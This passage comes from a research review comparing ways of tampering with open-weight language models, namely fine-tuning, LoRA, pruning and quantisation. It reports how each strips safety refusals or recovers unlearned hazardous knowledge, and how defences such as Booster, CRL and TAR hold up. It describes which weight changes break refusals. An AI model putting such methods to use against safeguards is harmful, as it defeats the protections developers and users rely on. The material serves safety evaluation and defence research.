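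Defences did better against weaker attacks. In one test, the team searched for good defence settings and limited both the attack's length and its share of harmful data. A defence called Booster then lowered the harm score from 0.56 to 0.07 on Qwen3-8B, but only from 0.56 to 0.41 on Llama-3-8B. Against the full-strength LoRA attack, neither of the two tuned defences brought any model's score below 0.82.

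One of the hardened Llama models, trained with a method called CRL, shows a similar split. It scored 0.26 after harmless fine-tuning, against 0.35 for the ordinary version, but both averaged 0.85 under malicious attacks. This gives developers some reason to use such a defence against accidents, but very little reason to use it against deliberate misuse.

### What the benchmark leaves out

Eight of the suite's nine kinds of tampering are fine-tuning, and the ninth doesn't change the weights. The suite includes no editing, projection, pruning, merging, quantisation or distillation, so it can be used to rank datasets and training methods within fine-tuning, but not to rank the classes.

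Adding figures from other studies wouldn't fill the gap, because most studies of quantisation test the copies that people ordinarily download, while TamperBench reports the worst of 40 attempts to do damage. Fine-tuning could look more dangerous than quantisation in a combined table just because testers had tried harder to do damage with it. TamperBench's main experiments also test only refusals, so they could miss emergent misalignment.

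In an account of open problems published in a journal in March 2026, Casper and colleagues ask which modifications a worst-case test should include. They want tests to cover the full list of tampering methods and also how far simple changes raise a model's abilities, which a refusal test would not measure. A little training or longer reasoning can lift a model well above its advertised performance.

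Testing everything would take too many resources, and nobody yet knows which attacks are necessary to test and which are redundant. Researchers also disagree on how to measure the resources an attack needs, variously counting tokens, training steps, compute or effort. As far as Casper and colleagues knew, OpenAI's gpt-oss was the only frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported pre-release tests of hostile fine-tuning.

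### What prompt tests miss

One way to find redundant attacks is to check whether the results of one predict the results of another. *Model Tampering Attacks Enable More Rigorous Evaluations of LLM Capabilities* (Che, Casper and colleagues, 2025) did this with 65 versions of Llama-3-8B-Instruct that had been modified to unlearn hazardous biology. Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. Of the other six, two disturbed the model's internal representations, one pruned weights, one fine-tuned the model on harmless text, and two fine-tuned it to bring the hazardous knowledge back.

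They rated each unlearning method by how much hazardous knowledge it removed, minus the general ability it cost:

$$S=\frac{(\text{fall in hazardous knowledge})-(\text{fall in general ability})}{(\text{original hazardous knowledge})-(\text{guessing})}$$

The best method lowered the share of hazardous questions answered correctly from 70% to 26%, close to the 25% expected from guessing, and lowered general ability by about one point. Its score was (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45, or about 0.96. The best prompt attack raised the share of correct answers only to 28%, so a tester who tried only prompt attacks would have concluded that the knowledge was gone. The best tampering attack raised it to 66% with very little further training, which suggests that most of the knowledge had stayed in the weights.

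TAR was again the most resistant, at 36% after the strongest attack. But it had lowered the model's general ability by 38 points, for a score of 0.09, and the model's writing was often not fluent.

Hostile fine-tuning tests are also useful to a developer who never releases the weights. Nobody can try every prompt, so prompt tests can show only the minimum harm a model is capable of. The better of the two hostile fine-tuning attacks matched or beat the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 versions. It matched or beat private prompt attacks from the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, on 60. Hostile fine-tuning therefore gives a cautious estimate of what an unknown prompt might achieve, though the exceptions show that it isn't a guaranteed upper limit.

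The most interesting result for classification is that the attacks did not group by operation. Pruning and harmless fine-tuning tended to work on the same versions as the simpler prompt attacks, while hostile fine-tuning did not follow this pattern. Harmless LoRA therefore grouped with pruning, a different operation, rather than with hostile LoRA, which is the same operation. The two hostile attacks also differed from each other in which versions they worked on. An average like TamperBench's could hide such differences.

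Three underlying patterns accounted for 89% of the variation across all 11 attacks, and Che and colleagues take this as a sign that different attacks exploit related mechanisms. The figure may be high partly because their analysis, as they describe it, gives more influence to attacks whose results vary more. If one attack's results had a standard deviation of 15 points and ten unrelated attacks had 3 points each, the first would account for 225 / (225 + 90), or 71%, of the variation. The 65 versions also came from one base model, and nearly all were snapshots from eight unlearning methods, so they are far from 65 independent cases.

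### Why might different operations do similar damage?

Part of the similarity in TamperBench probably comes from the limits of the scoring scale. After malicious tampering, Llama-3-8B-Instruct refused only 10% of the time, and its answers averaged 4.82 out of 5 for specificity. A more damaging operation could have moved these scores only slightly further.

Another explanation is that refusals depend on a small part of the model, which many operations can disturb. The main early evidence comes from *Assessing the Brittleness of Safety Alignment via Pruning and Low-Rank Modifications* (2024), in which Wei, Huang and colleagues searched two Llama 2 chat models for parts that mattered for refusing but little for anything else. These parts made up about 3% of the weights when they searched individual weights, and about 2.5% of the ranks when they searched low-rank components.

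Removing either part made most attacks succeed. In one low-rank case, between 71% and 97% of attacks worked, depending on the type of attack, while average accuracy on six ability tests stayed at 58%. When the team removed individual weights (pruning), accuracy stayed above 50%, though guessing would score roughly 38%. The team counted refusals by matching phrases, so the exact rates are uncertain, but pruning and a low-rank change both broke the same behaviour despite being quite different operations.

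The separation depended on excluding everything that also mattered for general ability. When the team removed the weights that mattered most for refusing without this exclusion, accuracy fell to about 35%. Removing the weights that mattered least for refusing made the model slightly safer.

Later work casts doubt on the idea of a separate safety region. Ponkshe, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Subspaces are Not Linearly Distinct*, studied five Llama and Qwen models. Some defences assume that safety training changes the weights along directions of its own, which a developer could then protect. To test this, the team took the weight difference between each base model and its safety-trained version and found the k strongest directions, the columns of a matrix U. They then measured what share of a later fine-tuning update lay along those directions:

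$$P=UU^{\top},\qquad E=\frac{\|P\,\Delta W\|^2}{\|\Delta W\|^2}$$

Suppose (1, 0) is the only safety direction. P then keeps only the top row of ΔW₁ from the earlier sections, which is (1, 1). The squares of that row's entries add up to 2, and the squares of all the matrix's entries add up to 10, so E is 20%.

If safety had its own directions, harmful training should use them more than useful training does. It didn't. The share was about the same for both, and no higher than for random directions. Which directions the team kept did affect behaviour, however. They fine-tuned models on mathematics problems mixed with harmful examples, then applied only part of the resulting update. These are the results for the smallest Qwen model, with harm scored from 1 to 5:

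| Part of the update applied | Mathematics correct | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 47% | 1.55 |
| Half the directions, chosen at random | 52% | 1.68 |
| Half the directions, strongest in safety training | 55% | 1.80 |
| All | 60% | 2.16 |

The directions from safety training accounted for more of the harm than random directions did, but also for more of the mathematical ability. Ponkshe and colleagues conclude that any change in these directions has a large effect. That would help explain why different operations weaken refusals, since a change made for almost any reason can affect sensitive directions and alter several behaviours at once. However, the harm score in this model moved by only 0.6 on a four-point range, so the test could have missed a modest separation.

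The team also compared whole sets of directions. In the developers' released safety-trained models, harmful updates overlapped most with useful updates and less with the original safety training. This is suggestive, but the harmful and useful updates started from the same safety-trained model, which alone may make them alike. The measure also ignores sign, so it can't distinguish safety training from its exact reversal.

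The two studies conflict less than their titles suggest because they tested different things. Wei and colleagues removed parts of a finished model, and Ponkshe and colleagues looked at where new training changes a model. Refusals can depend on a small part of a model even if later training can bypass that part. Wei and colleagues saw this when they froze the weights most important for refusing and fine-tuned the rest on harmless data. In the longest test, 94% of harmful requests succeeded with nothing frozen and 89% with about two-thirds of the weights frozen. Wei and colleagues suggest that training had created new pathways, which is also one explanation for refusals that return after a projection.

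Both results count against defending refusals by guarding one fixed region. They leave room for partial protection, which WSR-Tune did give some models.

### A fair comparison

When researchers compare classes, the operation, the intent behind it, the data and the effort spent searching usually vary together. TamperBench isolates the operation in one comparison, between full fine-tuning and LoRA. Despite their names, its malicious and harmless categories mainly compare data rather than intent, because researchers searched for harm in both.

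Search effort can hide a real difference between operations. Suppose that 20% of the possible settings for one operation remove a model's refusals, but only 5% of the settings for another do. If the trials are independent, the chance that at least one of n trials succeeds is

$$1-(1-p)^n$$

After one trial, the chances for the two operations are 20% and 5%. After 40, they are nearly 100% and 87%, so the operations look almost equally dangerous. The one-trial figures matter more to someone who changes a model once for an ordinary purpose, while the 40-trial figures matter more to someone defending against an attacker who keeps trying. A good comparison would report both by plotting harm against the number of trials.

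A direct comparison would start from the same models and give every operation the same goal and the same examples. Fine-tuning can train on the examples directly, editing formulas and projections can use them to compute the weight change, and pruning can use them to choose which weights to remove. For merging and distillation, the examples can be used to train the second parent or the teacher. Much of this work could be done without producing a dangerous model if the goal were protective, such as refusing one more kind of request. A harmless goal would show accidental damage to safety.

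Quantisation has no target, so it needs a different control, such as the errors of equal size in Kaya's study. The same kind of control would also work for the other operations. If a rank-one edit weakens refusals no more than a random rank-one change of equal size, the damage comes from disturbing the weights, and little of it is specific to editing.

To compare the classes fairly, researchers would have to run each operation at several strengths and compare the results at an equal loss of general ability. Matching the size of the changes is not enough by itself, because a rank-one edit concentrates its change in one matrix, while rounding spreads it over the whole model. Researchers would also need prompts not used in the search, and separate tests for refusals, hazardous knowledge and misbehaviour on unrelated subjects. They should report each model's results alongside the averages, since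 models can respond very differently to the same training.

All of this is feasible. Testing five models with eight operations, two goals and 40 trials per combination would take 3,200 runs. TamperBench's main experiment took about 6,700, nearly all of which were variations on fine-tuning.
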